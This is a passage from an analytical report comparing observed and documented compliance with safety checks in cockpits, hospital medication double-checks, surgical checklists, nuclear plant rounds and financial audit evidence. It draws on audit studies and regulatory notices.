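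| Used the checklist to set items instead of verifying them | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| Responded without looking | 43 | 7 (16%) |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| Started a checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Performed a checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for a checklist | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Made a callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Omitted a required verification | 113 | 1 (1%) |
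| Did not monitor the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 (13%) |
| Departed from a primary procedure | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

Berman's figures are far higher than those from ordinary audits. The early LOSA analysis found 1.84 errors per flight, about an eighth of his rate. He recorded at least one checklist deviation on 68% of flights, compared with 26% in the archive. The researchers say the difference arose because he deliberately recorded minor deviations and focused on checklists and monitoring, which a typical LOSA observer can't follow in such detail. An observed rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how small a deviation the observer counted.

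These airlines mostly used the same set-then-verify method as Northwest. In the most common checklist deviation, crews skipped the first stage and set each item as they read it out. On one descent checklist, this left nobody scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings, because the scan was part of the first stage and was not on the list. Crews usually ran that checklist this way, so the researchers suspected that the procedure itself was badly suited to a real descent.

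A voice recorder, such as the one from the Dallas crash, can't reveal whether a pilot responded without looking. One first officer kept his eyes on the checklist card instead of looking up at the overhead switches. A captain answered "on" for an air supply that was off, and may have looked at the switch and seen what he expected. Berman judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he could not detect a pilot who faced the right panel without reading it. The 43 cases also include some in which a pilot looked only after answering.

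The deviation rate depends on the denominator. The checklists for one of the aircraft types contained 80 challenges and 117 responses per flight. If every flight had as many, crews gave about 7,000 responses on the 60 flights and responded without looking about once in every 160. All 194 checklist deviations would come to 1.6 per 100 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman put the rate at "probably well under one percent" because they counted each way a pilot could get an item wrong as a separate opportunity for error.

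Pilots may often miss a particular required check even when the average rate of missed checks is low. About 140 of the late or missing callouts were "1,000 feet to go", which a pilot must make as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews failed to make it on time in around a third of cases, often making the call only after an automatic chime had prompted them. A witness at the hearing on the Detroit crash described the same habit. The call is supposed to protect against the crew setting the wrong altitude in the autopilot, and in that case the chime may not sound.

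According to a rule of thumb in the FAA's guide, if 5% of crews miss a callout, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% miss it, the airline should look at the procedure. Dismukes and Berman doubted that urging pilots to try harder would change much. They suggested studying whether airlines could accept that the call will often come after the chime, and concentrate on preventing wrong altitude settings.

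### How much the crews caught

Crews, controllers and others caught only 161 of the 899 deviations. The two pilots caught 129, or 14% of all deviations. Controllers caught 17, Berman caught 11, and flight attendants and aircraft systems caught two each.

These figures probably understate how well pilots catch errors that matter. Pilots have little reason to interrupt a colleague who is setting items from the checklist instead of verifying them, and it is too late to make a callout once the aircraft has levelled off. Crews did much better when a mistake had a visible effect. Someone caught 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems and 14 of 18 mistakes with the panel that controls the autopilot. However, the other 30 wrongly configured systems went uncorrected, even though checklists are meant to find such errors.

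Captains caught 28% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12% of those captains made while flying. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or mentioned fewer of those they noticed. In earlier simulator studies, the most common reason both captains and first officers gave for staying silent was that they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention.

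The researchers traced the outcomes on 31 of the flights and found that 460 of 518 deviations (89%) had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. Twelve led to further errors, and 44 produced an undesired aircraft state. Of those 44, only 5 were checklist deviations, 10 were monitoring deviations, and 29 were deviations in primary procedures. This is to be expected, because a missed check does harm only when something is already wrong.

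Unstable approaches were the most worrying exception. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point, and on eight the crew continued to land after passing the height at which the airline required them to abandon the approach. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, but one did not become stable until 200 feet. The monitoring pilot often omitted the required warnings, perhaps because the flying pilot already seemed overloaded or aware of the problem.

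### Why pilots miss checks

Dismukes and Berman call their explanations "somewhat speculative" because they did not discuss the deviations with the crews. Their main explanation is that practice makes a checklist automatic. After thousands of repetitions, a pilot can answer without deciding to, and reading each item from the card feels slow and clumsy. A pilot may also remember setting a switch on an earlier flight, perhaps only hours before, and mistake that for having set it on this one. Even a pilot who does look expects the right setting, because it has nearly always been right.

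Pilots also get almost no feedback on their checks. Unlike a bad landing, which is obvious at once, a careless check usually has no consequences, so pilots can become less careful without noticing. Some written procedures make this worse by not specifying whether a pilot must look at an item again or may answer from memory.

Dismukes and Berman also blame time pressure, but their data offer little direct support for this. Crews on the 15 late flights did not make significantly more deviations than other crews. However, a sample this small could easily miss a real effect, and crews can be rushed even when their flight is on time.

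The clearest difference was between crews on their first day together, who averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, and other crews, who averaged 13.9. Familiarity seems to help pilots coordinate, though the Bedford crew shows that an established pair can also share a bad habit.

The researchers recommend that pilots check more slowly and deliberately. One first officer whom Berman watched pointed to each overhead switch as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to it. They also suggest that airlines break up checklist items that cover several controls. When the item was "hydraulics" and the answer "checked and on", some pilots looked at the switches overhead but not at the gauges in front of them.

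### Audits at single airlines, and what changed after them

An audit can help an airline's managers look for the sources of such errors. Regional Express, an Australian airline, was formed by the merger of two companies that had flown the same types of aircraft with different procedures. *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* (Eames-Brown, 2007) describes how the airline used a LOSA to look for leftover differences that formal flight checks don't usually reveal. In April and May 2005, six observers watched 57 flights by 30 crews.

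Every flight involved at least one threat, and the average was 4.9. The airline's own operations produced 114 of the 281 threats, and 82 of those 114 arose before take-off. Problems with ground staff and loading alone affected 46% of flights. Checklist errors in the LOSA archive are also most common before departure, so airlines might prevent some of them by reducing interruptions at the gate. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because crews have the most checklist items to complete then. Many crews also appear in the sample more than once, and the NASA data suggest that crews are fairly consistent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of flights.

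Continental provided the best-known evidence of improvement. After its 1996 audit, it trained every pilot in managing errors and made other changes across the company. When it repeated the audit in 2000, approaches that broke its stability rules had fallen by 70%, and its manager of human factors training reported a "sizeable improvement" in checklist use. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance alone if the audits were reasonably large. But without a similar airline that made no changes, there is no way to separate the effect of the training from everything else that happened in those four years.

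IranAir also reported improvement. Darby (2012), in *Drawing the Line*, describes the airline's first audit in 2009, in which observers found errors on 94% of flights and as many as 20 on one flight. The airline revised some procedures, changed its training and sent memos to the pilots of each fleet. In the second audit, results improved in every subcategory of error. However, the airline set a minimum of only 10 observations per fleet, a fifth of what the FAA recommends. An airline that picks its worst results as targets should also expect some of them to improve by chance in the next audit.

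An invented example in the FAA's guide shows how easy it is to read too much into a repeat audit. In it, unstable approaches fall from 16% to 12% between two audits, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. With 300 flights in each audit, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if nothing had changed.

The guide is more cautious about checklists. It warns that better adherence after an audit may be "simply cosmetic", with pilots following the procedure more closely but catching no more errors. To find out, an airline would have to compare audits on the share of errors crews caught as well as the share of checklists they completed.

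## What observers find when nurses double-check medicines

Observers on a hospital ward can often tell whether checking an action made it more likely to be right, something cockpit observers can rarely do. They can compare what a nurse gives with the doctor's order in the patient's chart. Ward studies have therefore measured both how often nurses do the required checks and whether checked doses contain fewer errors.

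### The steps of a double-check

At Derbyshire Children's Hospital in England, two qualified staff, usually registered nurses, had to check every medicine before a child received it. The doctoral thesis *Medication errors in children* (Alsulami, 2013) divides the procedure into 11 steps, with four more for intravenous drugs.

Both nurses confirm from the chart that the dose is due, the route suits the child and the child is not allergic to the drug. They check that the drug and its form match the prescription and that the drug has not expired. Each nurse calculates the dose separately and they compare results, then both check the amount measured out. At the bedside, they compare the child's wristband with the chart, stay while the child takes the medicine, and sign the record. For an intravenous drug, they also check the fluid that dilutes it, the pump settings, the speed of any bolus (a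 dose injected over a few minutes) and the label on the syringe of saline used to flush the line.

In Alsulami's list, only the dose calculation has to be independent.

Hospitals differ in when they require a double-check. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of hospitals required one for injected chemotherapy, 85% for intravenous drugs in general and 75% for oral chemotherapy. Among the 16 trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, one required a double-check at every stage from the cupboard to the bedside, though its staff acknowledged that this wasn't always practical. Two others let a nurse give most intravenous drugs alone. A nurse who gave an ordinary intravenous antibiotic alone would break the rule at the first trust but not at the other two.

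### 3,563 required checks in Sydney

The most detailed count comes from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, where Westbrook and colleagues observed nine medical and surgical wards between April and September 2016. Seven observers, all qualified in nursing or pharmacy, shadowed 298 nurses on weekdays and weekends between 7 am and 10 pm. More than 95% of the nurses agreed to take part. The observers watched them give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children.

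The hospital exempted some medicines from double-checking. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from the Australian research centre where Westbrook worked, lists oral antibiotics, vitamins, creams, laxatives and nasal drops as examples. Two registered nurses had to independently check most other medicines. Enrolled nurses, who hold at least a diploma and work under a registered nurse's direction, needed a registered nurse to check every dose. Under these rules, 3,563 of the observed doses required a double-check and 1,577 did not.

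The observers sorted the checks by the steps they could see: comparing the medicine with the chart, checking the amount in the syringe and checking the final preparation. The researchers did not count checking the child's identity as part of the double-check.

| Type of check | What the observer saw | Doses that required a check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The nurses completed every visible step without sharing details | 36 (1.0%) |
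| Primed | One nurse gave the other details to be checked on at least one step | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or absent | The nurses left out at least one step, or no second nurse checked | 231 (6.5%) |

A check counted as primed if one nurse shared even a single detail with the other. The 3,296 primed checks could therefore include some where the nurse only named the drug and others where the nurse read out the drug, dose and volume before holding up the syringe. The researchers had no data on how much information each nurse shared, so they could not test whether the amount mattered.

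Nurses complied on 93.5% of doses if any completed check by two nurses counts, but only independent checks met the hospital's own standard. Vague rules probably don't explain the shortfall in independent checks, because the policy told nurses not to share details before or during the check and included a flow chart of both roles. The researchers acknowledge that many nurses may not have read or fully understood the policy, and they ask whether independent checking on this scale is possible on a busy ward.

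The odds that nurses completed a required check were 50% higher at weekends than on weekdays, and 58% higher when a registered nurse gave the drug than when an enrolled nurse did. The odds were 28% lower with the electronic medication system than with paper charts. The researchers suggest that this was because both nurses had to log on to the electronic system, which takes longer than signing a chart.

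### The time a double-check takes

The observers timed 803 checks, from when the second nurse joined her colleague until she finished checking. The average was 6.4 minutes overall, 7.9 for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for other medicines. These times cover only the second nurse and exclude the time spent looking for her, but they may include some waiting while her colleague prepared the drug.

The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and about 69% of them required a double-check. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. Westbrook and colleagues estimated the cost at about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

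Their figure comes to 107 hours per 1,000 checks. A much earlier trial on an Australian geriatric unit estimated that single-checking would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses, or about a minute per dose. That trial covered only oral, inhaled and topical medicines for adults, which are usually simpler to prepare than a child's infusion. Even so, the difference is sixfold, so a hospital should time its own checks before estimating the total time they take.

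### Whether checked doses had fewer errors

The Sydney observers had no access to the children's medication charts. They entered the drug, strength, dose, route and infusion rate on a handheld device as they watched. To avoid bias, a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared these entries with the charts to identify errors.

The reviewer defined errors broadly, as any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's medication policies. The 15 categories included the wrong drug, dose and infusion rate, but not doses given early or late. A single dose could involve several errors.

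| Double-check | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| Optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely on double-checked doses, after adjusting for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances. Where the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers also rated how much harm each error could have done. Voluntary checks were associated with less severe potential harm, but required checks had no clear association with severity.

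The analysis combined independent checks with primed ones because there were so few independent checks. Primed checks made up 99% of the combined group, so the result for required checks effectively compares a primed check with one nurse working alone. It provides no evidence that the primed check helped.

However, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The interval runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase, and the group without a double-check contained only 231 doses. The researchers also counted incomplete checks as no check. They recorded 104 of these across the whole study, so up to 104 of the 231 doses may have had a partial check. If a second nurse prevented an error during a partial check, single-checking would have looked better than it was.

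Nurses also don't skip checks at random. If they mostly skipped them for familiar doses, which would have had fewer errors anyway, this too could hide a benefit of checking. The statistical adjustment accounts for a nurse's experience and whether they were multitasking, but not how sure they felt about a particular dose.

The 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independence makes a difference, because an error rate estimated from 36 doses could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. ISMP recommends double-checks only if they are independent and hospitals use them selectively. In 2019, it argued that there was enough evidence to justify the time they take. Westbrook and colleagues disagree, but their results cannot settle the dispute, because almost none of the nurses they watched double-checked the way ISMP recommends.

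### Why voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors

Double-checking was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. These voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors, whereas required checks were not. Priming cannot explain the difference, because only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent. If the voluntary checks did prevent errors, primed checks can work in some circumstances.

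One possibility is that nurses ask for help when they are unsure of something, and the colleague then checks properly. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which fits this explanation. The types of error also fit it. There were 17.3 dose errors per 100 double-checked doses, against 29.0 per 100 doses that one nurse checked alone. This difference is larger than the difference in total errors, so other errors seem to have been slightly more common on the double-checked doses. A colleague asked about a dose might check it closely and pay less attention to everything else.

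Nurses who asked for voluntary checks may have been more careful to begin with, which could make the checks look more effective than they were. Voluntary checks were more common after 6 pm and when the nurse was not multitasking. The researchers adjusted for the circumstances they recorded, but could not adjust for conscientiousness. The nurses who asked could also have been inexperienced and unsure of the dose, and so would probably have made more errors. In that case, voluntary checks would be more effective than the figures suggest.

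The medicines also differed. Those that required a check had about twice the error rate of the others and included most injections and infusions. Some intravenous errors happen after the check, such as when a nurse injects a correctly prepared drug too quickly. A check beforehand cannot prevent that, though it can catch a mistake such as pouring too much vitamin syrup.

The contrast between voluntary and required checks may be due to chance. Only one of the two odds ratios is statistically significant, but their confidence intervals mostly overlap. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if both kinds of check had the same effect, a gap at least this large would arise about three times in ten. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that routine primed checks had no large benefit than that voluntary checks are superior.

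### Step by step in Derbyshire

The Sydney categories do not show which steps of a check nurses leave out. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014), in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration*, recorded each step separately at the Derbyshire hospital. Between April and July 2012, Alsulami watched nurses give 2,000 doses to 876 children on a medical ward, a surgical ward and two intensive care units. His thesis gives the full results.

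| Step | Share of doses on which nurses double-checked it |
|---|---|
| Both nurses signed the record | 99% |
| Amount measured | 99% |
| Correct drug | 98% |
| Route | 97% |
| Patient's identity | 96% |
| Expiry date | 95% |
| Allergies | 93% |
| Dose due | 92% |
| Form of the drug | 90% |
| Both nurses present when the child took the medicine | 83% |
| Dose calculation | 30% |
| *Intravenous drugs only (302 doses)* | |
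| Diluent and its volume | 93% |
| Pump volume and rate | 92% |
| Speed of the bolus | 71% |
| Flush syringe labelled | 67% |

The lowest rate was for independent calculation, the only step that explicitly required independent work. The true rate may be higher. Alsulami writes that the calculation was often "not obviously performed", and an observer could not see a nurse work out a familiar dose in her head. About 62% of the doses were common painkillers such as paracetamol, so nurses probably often calculated this way. They may also not have known that they had to calculate separately. When Alsulami surveyed nurses at a UK children's hospital, only one of 35 definitions of double-checking matched the hospital's policy.

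The bedside figure is more reliable because an observer can easily see whether a second nurse is there. Both nurses signed for 1,987 doses but were present together for only 1,667. So at least 320 doses had two signatures even though one of the nurses had not seen the child take the medicine.

Nurses did most of the steps more often at weekends. Independent calculation rose from 25% of doses on weekdays to 48%, and Alsulami suggests this was because nurses faced fewer interruptions. But intravenous drugs made up 32% of weekend doses and only 11% of weekday doses, so nurses may have had more doses that needed a visible calculation. The bedside check fell from 87% on weekdays to 68% at weekends, which fewer interruptions would not explain.

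Alsulami recorded 191 administration errors, or 9.6 per 100 doses. In 64 of them, a nurse left the medicine for a parent to give and did not watch, which is itself a missed check. The others included 51 errors of technique, mostly injecting a drug too fast, and 44 errors of preparation, such as an unlabelled flush syringe. Excluding the 64 errors involving parents, the rate was 6.4 per 100. Sydney's rate was about 11 times as high, at 72 per 100 where a double-check was required, but the two rates don't fairly compare how careful the nurses were. The Sydney reviewer compared every dose with the chart, the manufacturer's instructions and the hospital's policies, and most of the Derbyshire doses were simple oral medicines.

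Alsulami found no dosing errors on these wards, even though he saw both nurses calculate the dose less than a third of the time. Skipping the calculation could still be dangerous with an unfamiliar drug or a premature baby, and only 53 of the 2,000 doses came from the neonatal unit.

Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2013) concluded in a conference abstract on the same observations, *Adherence of paediatric nurses to double checking process steps during medication administration*, that double-checking failed to prevent most of the errors they observed. A hospital can learn little from that conclusion about how well the check works, because the study counted only errors that occurred despite the check. It left out, for example, a wrong dose that a nurse corrected before the child took it.

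### How the definition changes the observed rate

Different ways of summarising the Derbyshire results give very different overall rates. Nurses completed an average of 88% of the 11 steps that the policy required for every dose. But they completed all 11 on at most 30% of doses, because they did the calculation on only 30%. If they missed each step independently of the others, they would have completed all 11 on about 16% of doses. An American government agency's summary of the paper reports that nurses independently double-checked only 30% of drug administrations. A reader could easily miss that this figure refers only to the calculation.

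Dutch hospitals all introduced a protocol for giving injectable medicines, and observers watched nurses give 2,154 doses at 19 of these hospitals in 2011 and 2012. *Nurse compliance with a protocol for safe injectable medication administration* (Schutijser, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2018) reports that nurses completed the whole protocol only 19% of the time. They missed the second nurse's check more often than any other step.

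*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), gives a range of 52% to 97% for the second check alone in three observational studies of adult patients. Two of the studies reported 81% and 97%, so the rate in the third, the Dutch study, must be 52%. The Dutch nurses took an average of 3 minutes 26 seconds to complete the whole protocol, little more than half the time that the second nurse alone spent on a check in Sydney.

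The 97% figure comes from a study by Manias and colleagues of 12 newly graduated nurses at an Australian teaching hospital. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, it applies only to preparation in the medication room, where colleagues were close by. The same nurses had a second check in 80% of cases at the bedside.

| Study | Setting and sample | Independence | What counted as compliance | Observed rate |
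|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | Australian children's hospital, 3,563 doses | Nurses share no details before or during the check | Every visible step independent | 1% |
| | | Not required | Every visible step completed | 93.5% |
| Alsulami | English children's hospital, 2,000 doses | Each nurse calculates separately | Dose calculation | 30% |
| | | Required only for the calculation | Average of 11 steps | 88% |
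| Manias and colleagues | Australian teaching hospital, 175 doses | Not specified | Second check during preparation | 97% |
| | | Not specified | Second check at the bedside | 80% |
| Dutch evaluation | 19 hospitals, 2,154 injectable doses | Not separated from priming | Second nurse's check | 52% |
| | | Not separated from priming | Whole protocol | 19% |
| Härkänen and colleagues | Finnish hospital, adult wards, 1,058 doses | Accounts differ | Double-check | 81% |

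How a study defines a double-check can therefore affect the rate far more than which hospital it observes. If any completed double-check counts, the rate was 93.5% among the Sydney nurses and 52% among the Dutch nurses. The Sydney rate falls to 1% if only independent checks count, and the Dutch study has no equivalent figure.

It can be hard to tell which definition of double-checking a study used. Koyama and colleagues, including Westbrook, describe the Finnish double-checks as independent, but in another paper Westbrook and colleagues write that the Finnish study did not define double-checking.

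There is little recent evidence from real wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, published in April 2026, covers 14 studies from research up to November 2024. The Sydney study is the latest of these to report a rate from direct observation. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted hazards. They performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% checked any other item. This is weak evidence about everyday practice, because people looking for hazards in an exercise may neglect a procedure they would follow on a ward.

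### What the checks catch

Härkänen and colleagues found a stronger association between double-checking and fewer errors than the Sydney researchers did. They watched 32 nurses on four adult wards, and the odds of an error were 56% lower for double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but more careful nurses may again have been more likely to arrange a double-check.

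In a study of 12 rural American hospitals, also described by Koyama and colleagues, observers found that 9 of 10 errors reached the patient where staff used double-checks, compared with 16 of 23 where they used single checks and 4 of 12 where they used barcode scanning. Double-checking had the highest share, but if two fewer of its 10 errors had reached patients, its share would have been about the same as that of single-checking.

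These studies all concentrate on mistakes in preparing or giving a drug. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What do double-check routines actually detect?*, instead observed nurses double-checking chemotherapy and recorded the inconsistencies the nurses found. About half were mismatches between the order and the drug label. The nurses found the other half by using their own knowledge, for example of whether an order was plausible. Three-quarters of the inconsistencies could be traced to inappropriate orders, and finding the inconsistencies led to 33 corrections or other follow-up actions.

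The Sydney study could not detect this benefit because it used the doctor's order as its main standard. Suppose a doctor orders ten times the right dose and the second nurse notices. The doctor corrects the chart, the child receives the right amount, and the reviewer finds no error. If nobody notices, the child receives the overdose, but the reviewer may still find no error because the dose matches the chart. Required checks could therefore prevent some serious prescribing errors without changing the odds ratio of 0.89. Some of these errors might be caught without a second nurse, since a nurse working alone also reads the order and may notice that the dose is too high.

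## Signed records compared with what was seen or recorded

On the Derbyshire wards, two nurses signed for many doses without having been at the bedside together. An audit can detect such a gap between documented and observed rates only if it has a second source that does not depend on the person who signed, such as an observer, a recording or an electronic door lock.

### The surgical safety checklist

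The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has three parts, which the operating team goes through aloud. The sign-in comes before the anaesthetic, the time-out before the first incision, and the sign-out, which is a set of checks rather than a signature, before the patient leaves the room. A hospital may record each part with a single tick, which shows how often each part was recorded as done but not which items the team checked.

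In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) reported that teams at a children's hospital typically checked only 4 of the 13 items. A tick for the whole list would therefore have included 9 items that the team had not checked. The researchers attributed the missed checks to how the hospital had introduced the checklist and explained it to staff.

Colorado hospitals reported that using the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained team members at ten hospitals made 854 direct observations, recording each component of the checklist. Compliance was below standard and differed between surgical specialties, so a single figure for a whole hospital would hide some of the problem.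 The ten hospitals were taking part in a quality improvement project, so others may have done worse.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what the tick is supposed to mean. In another set of operations, observers found that teams held 99% of the required time-outs and sign-outs, but properly checked every item in only 13% of the 80 time-outs and 3% of the 81 sign-outs. A hospital that recorded only whether the team had held a time-out could truthfully have reported 99%, but a tick meaning that the team had properly checked every item would have been false for about seven in eight time-outs.

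A separate box for each item would make the record clearer and show which items teams neglect, though a nurse could still tick all 13 without doing the checks. At a New Zealand hospital, teams that did the sign-in always confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure, but on average they covered only 56% of the sign-in items. They almost always skipped the sign-out.

Even a partial check can be worth doing. At one American hospital, observers found that teams covered an average of seven of the 11 items in a time-out, and 78% of the time-outs took a minute or less. The teams still identified problems in 7% of cases, and once they prevented an operation on the wrong part of the body. A documented rate doesn't show this either, because a time-out that finds a problem counts the same as one that couldn't have found any.

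Recordings can replace the observer in the room. Salgado, Barber and Danic used a digital audio recorder, which they called a "black box", to record teams going through a modified WHO checklist, then scored how faithfully each team had carried it out. Two people can score the same recording separately and replay any passage they disagree on, which an observer in the room cannot do. But a microphone, like the cockpit voice recorder at Dallas, records only sound. It picks up a nurse reading out the patient's name, but not whether she read it from the wristband or from the day's operating list. A video camera with a clear view could show which she used, but not whether she took in what she read.

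### Nuclear logs and door records

Operators at nuclear power plants walk regular rounds to inspect equipment and log readings or "SAT" (satisfactory). They often work alone, so nobody can confirm what they looked at. But some of the areas they inspect have doors that open only with a personal card, and the security department's computer, not the operators, records each use.

*Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the country's nuclear plants, reports that a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared logs with card records on 1 March 1992. An operator had logged "SAT" (satisfactory) for several areas, but according to the card records he had not entered some of them. The company then appointed a review team, which searched logs going back to the start of the plant's full-power licence and found more discrepancies.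 Some violated the plant's technical specifications, which are binding conditions of its licence, and some involved operators personally licensed by the NRC.

Other plants made the same comparison. At Millstone, several equipment operators had not completed rounds that they had logged, and the company extended its review to every operator in that job. At Oyster Creek, random comparisons of door records with operators' rounds found several more operators who had not completed theirs. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost his job, several resigned, and the companies suspended several others.

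At Haddam Neck, random checks of the records had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice. The strength of this evidence depends on how many entries the company checked. If one entry in 200 is false, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of missing every false entry, while a sample of 500 has only an 8% chance. Even if 100 entries all matched, the true rate of false entries could still be as high as about 3%. A small sample with no discrepancies can rule out widespread falsification, but not an occasional skipped round.

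### Proof of absence

To test a log entry, an investigator works out which doors the operator had to pass through to reach the equipment, and roughly when. The investigator then searches the security records for that operator's card at those doors. A missing record may have an innocent explanation, such as the operator following a colleague through an open door, using an entrance without a card reader, or signing for a round that someone else walked. Once the investigator has ruled these out, the missing record shows that the person who signed did not make the inspection.

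A matching record proves much less, because it shows only that the operator's card was used at the door. An operator who glances in and leaves can produce the same record as one who reads every gauge. If the system also records exits, the two times give the length of the visit. A 20-second visit could reveal that a ten-minute round wasn't completed, but even a ten-minute visit wouldn't show what the operator did there. The flight recorder at Bedford was more informative because its sensors measured parts that moved during the control check.

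In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia tested part of the instrumentation that shuts down the reactor. They did not follow the procedure properly, and they entered invented data on the calibration sheet. Door records would probably have shown that both were where they were supposed to be.

### Discrepancies at about 30 sites

After the 1992 notice, NRC inspectors checked whether each plant could obtain complete and accurate logs from its operators. The NRC published the results in October 1993 in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*. At about 30 sites, security records contradicted at least one log entry.

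That figure counts sites, whether they had one false entry or dozens, so it doesn't indicate what share of log entries were false. Plants with computerised doors in only a few areas could test few of their entries. Some companies greatly enlarged their samples after finding a first discrepancy, while others checked less, and those that checked more were more likely to be among the 30.

Several companies found that some radiation-protection technicians and fire-watch contractors, like operators, had signed for work they had not done. A fire watch patrols an area to make up for a gap in its normal fire protection, so a skipped patrol leaves that gap uncovered. The NRC was concerned about this loss of protection as well as the false records.

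Some of the inaccurate entries may have been made in good faith. At several plants, operators did not clearly understand what their signature on a log sheet meant. Some thought it confirmed only that somebody had done the round, so they could have seen nothing wrong with signing for a colleague's round. The nurses who thought their second signature covered only the contents of the syringe had a similar misunderstanding.

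Managers at one plant found that operators could not reasonably finish their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to put on and take off protective clothing whenever they entered or left a radiation-controlled area. Such a schedule forces operators to cut a round short, report that they can't finish, or sign for work they haven't done. Door records would show which rooms they missed, but not that the schedule was the cause.

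Other lapses would be hard to find in door records. Several companies found that operators who had to make more than one round in a shift were generally rigorous on the first and much less formal on the second. If they entered every room both times, the door records would look equally complete for both rounds.

The NRC issued a notice of violation to every company with false logs but imposed no fines, because the companies had found the problems themselves and had already disciplined the people responsible. This gave companies a reason to keep looking, but operators had less reason to be candid because the penalties for licensed operators ranged from unpaid leave to dismissal. Airlines that run a LOSA have to give up the power to punish, whereas a plant can punish people and still collect door records, which don't depend on the operator's cooperation. However, operators who know about the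 comparison may learn to swipe their cards and leave.

False entries also occur in electronic logs. Paradies (2018), writing for a firm that specialises in accident investigation, quotes an NRC statement about an inquiry completed in August 2017, which found that at least 13 operators had repeatedly failed to complete their rounds over three months but had entered data in an electronic log indicating that they had. An electronic log can record when someone typed a reading, but it can't show that the reading is real unless it is linked to the equipment.

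### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors often have to judge whether a check that someone signed for was actually done, and they have detailed rules for doing so. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of internal controls, the steps a company takes to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. One common control is a manager's monthly review of spending.

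The auditor has to determine whether such a control could catch a serious error if people carried it out as intended, and whether they do carry it out that way, with the authority and competence it requires. The standard lists four kinds of test, from the one that ordinarily produces the least evidence to the one that produces the most.

| Test | How an auditor could test a monthly spending review | Main weakness |
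|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager how she does the review | Not sufficient by itself, because it relies on what people report |
| Observation | Watch her do one | Covers only that occasion, and she may be more careful than usual |
| Inspection of documents | Read the figures she reviewed, her queries and any corrections | Depends on what the documents contain and who produced them |
| Re-performance | Analyse the same figures independently and compare the results | Takes more work, and reveals little if the figures contained nothing to find |

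Signatures on wards and in nuclear plants often proved unreliable, but one reason for ranking documents above observation is that observation covers so little time. *AS 1105*, PCAOB's general standard on evidence, notes that observation is limited to the moment it takes place, and that being watched may change how people work. An auditor who watches the March review learns little about the other eleven months, which documents can cover.

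The auditors' ranking also makes more sense when the documents show some of the work. A spreadsheet with a manager's questions, the answers she received and the corrections that followed is hard to produce without doing a review. On a ward where the record of a double-check is only two signatures, which take seconds to write, an observer can learn far more than someone reading the chart, so the ranking does not apply directly there.

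### What a signature proves

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that verifying that someone signed off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". The same reasoning would apply to a logged click on an AI agent's approval request.

A signature may still be good evidence of authorisation, and AS 1105 gives checking records for such evidence as an example of a legitimate test. If only a director may approve payments above a certain amount, her genuine signature shows that she approved the payment and accepted responsibility for it, but not that she read the invoice.

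According to AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If managers can sign reviews without reading them, a thousand signed reviews are no better evidence than ten that the managers read what they signed.

An auditor also cannot conclude from error-free accounts that a review works, because the figures may have been correct before anyone reviewed them. PCAOB standards therefore require the auditor to test the control directly. Someone could likewise have mistaken the Bedford pilots' earlier safe take-offs for evidence that their checks worked.

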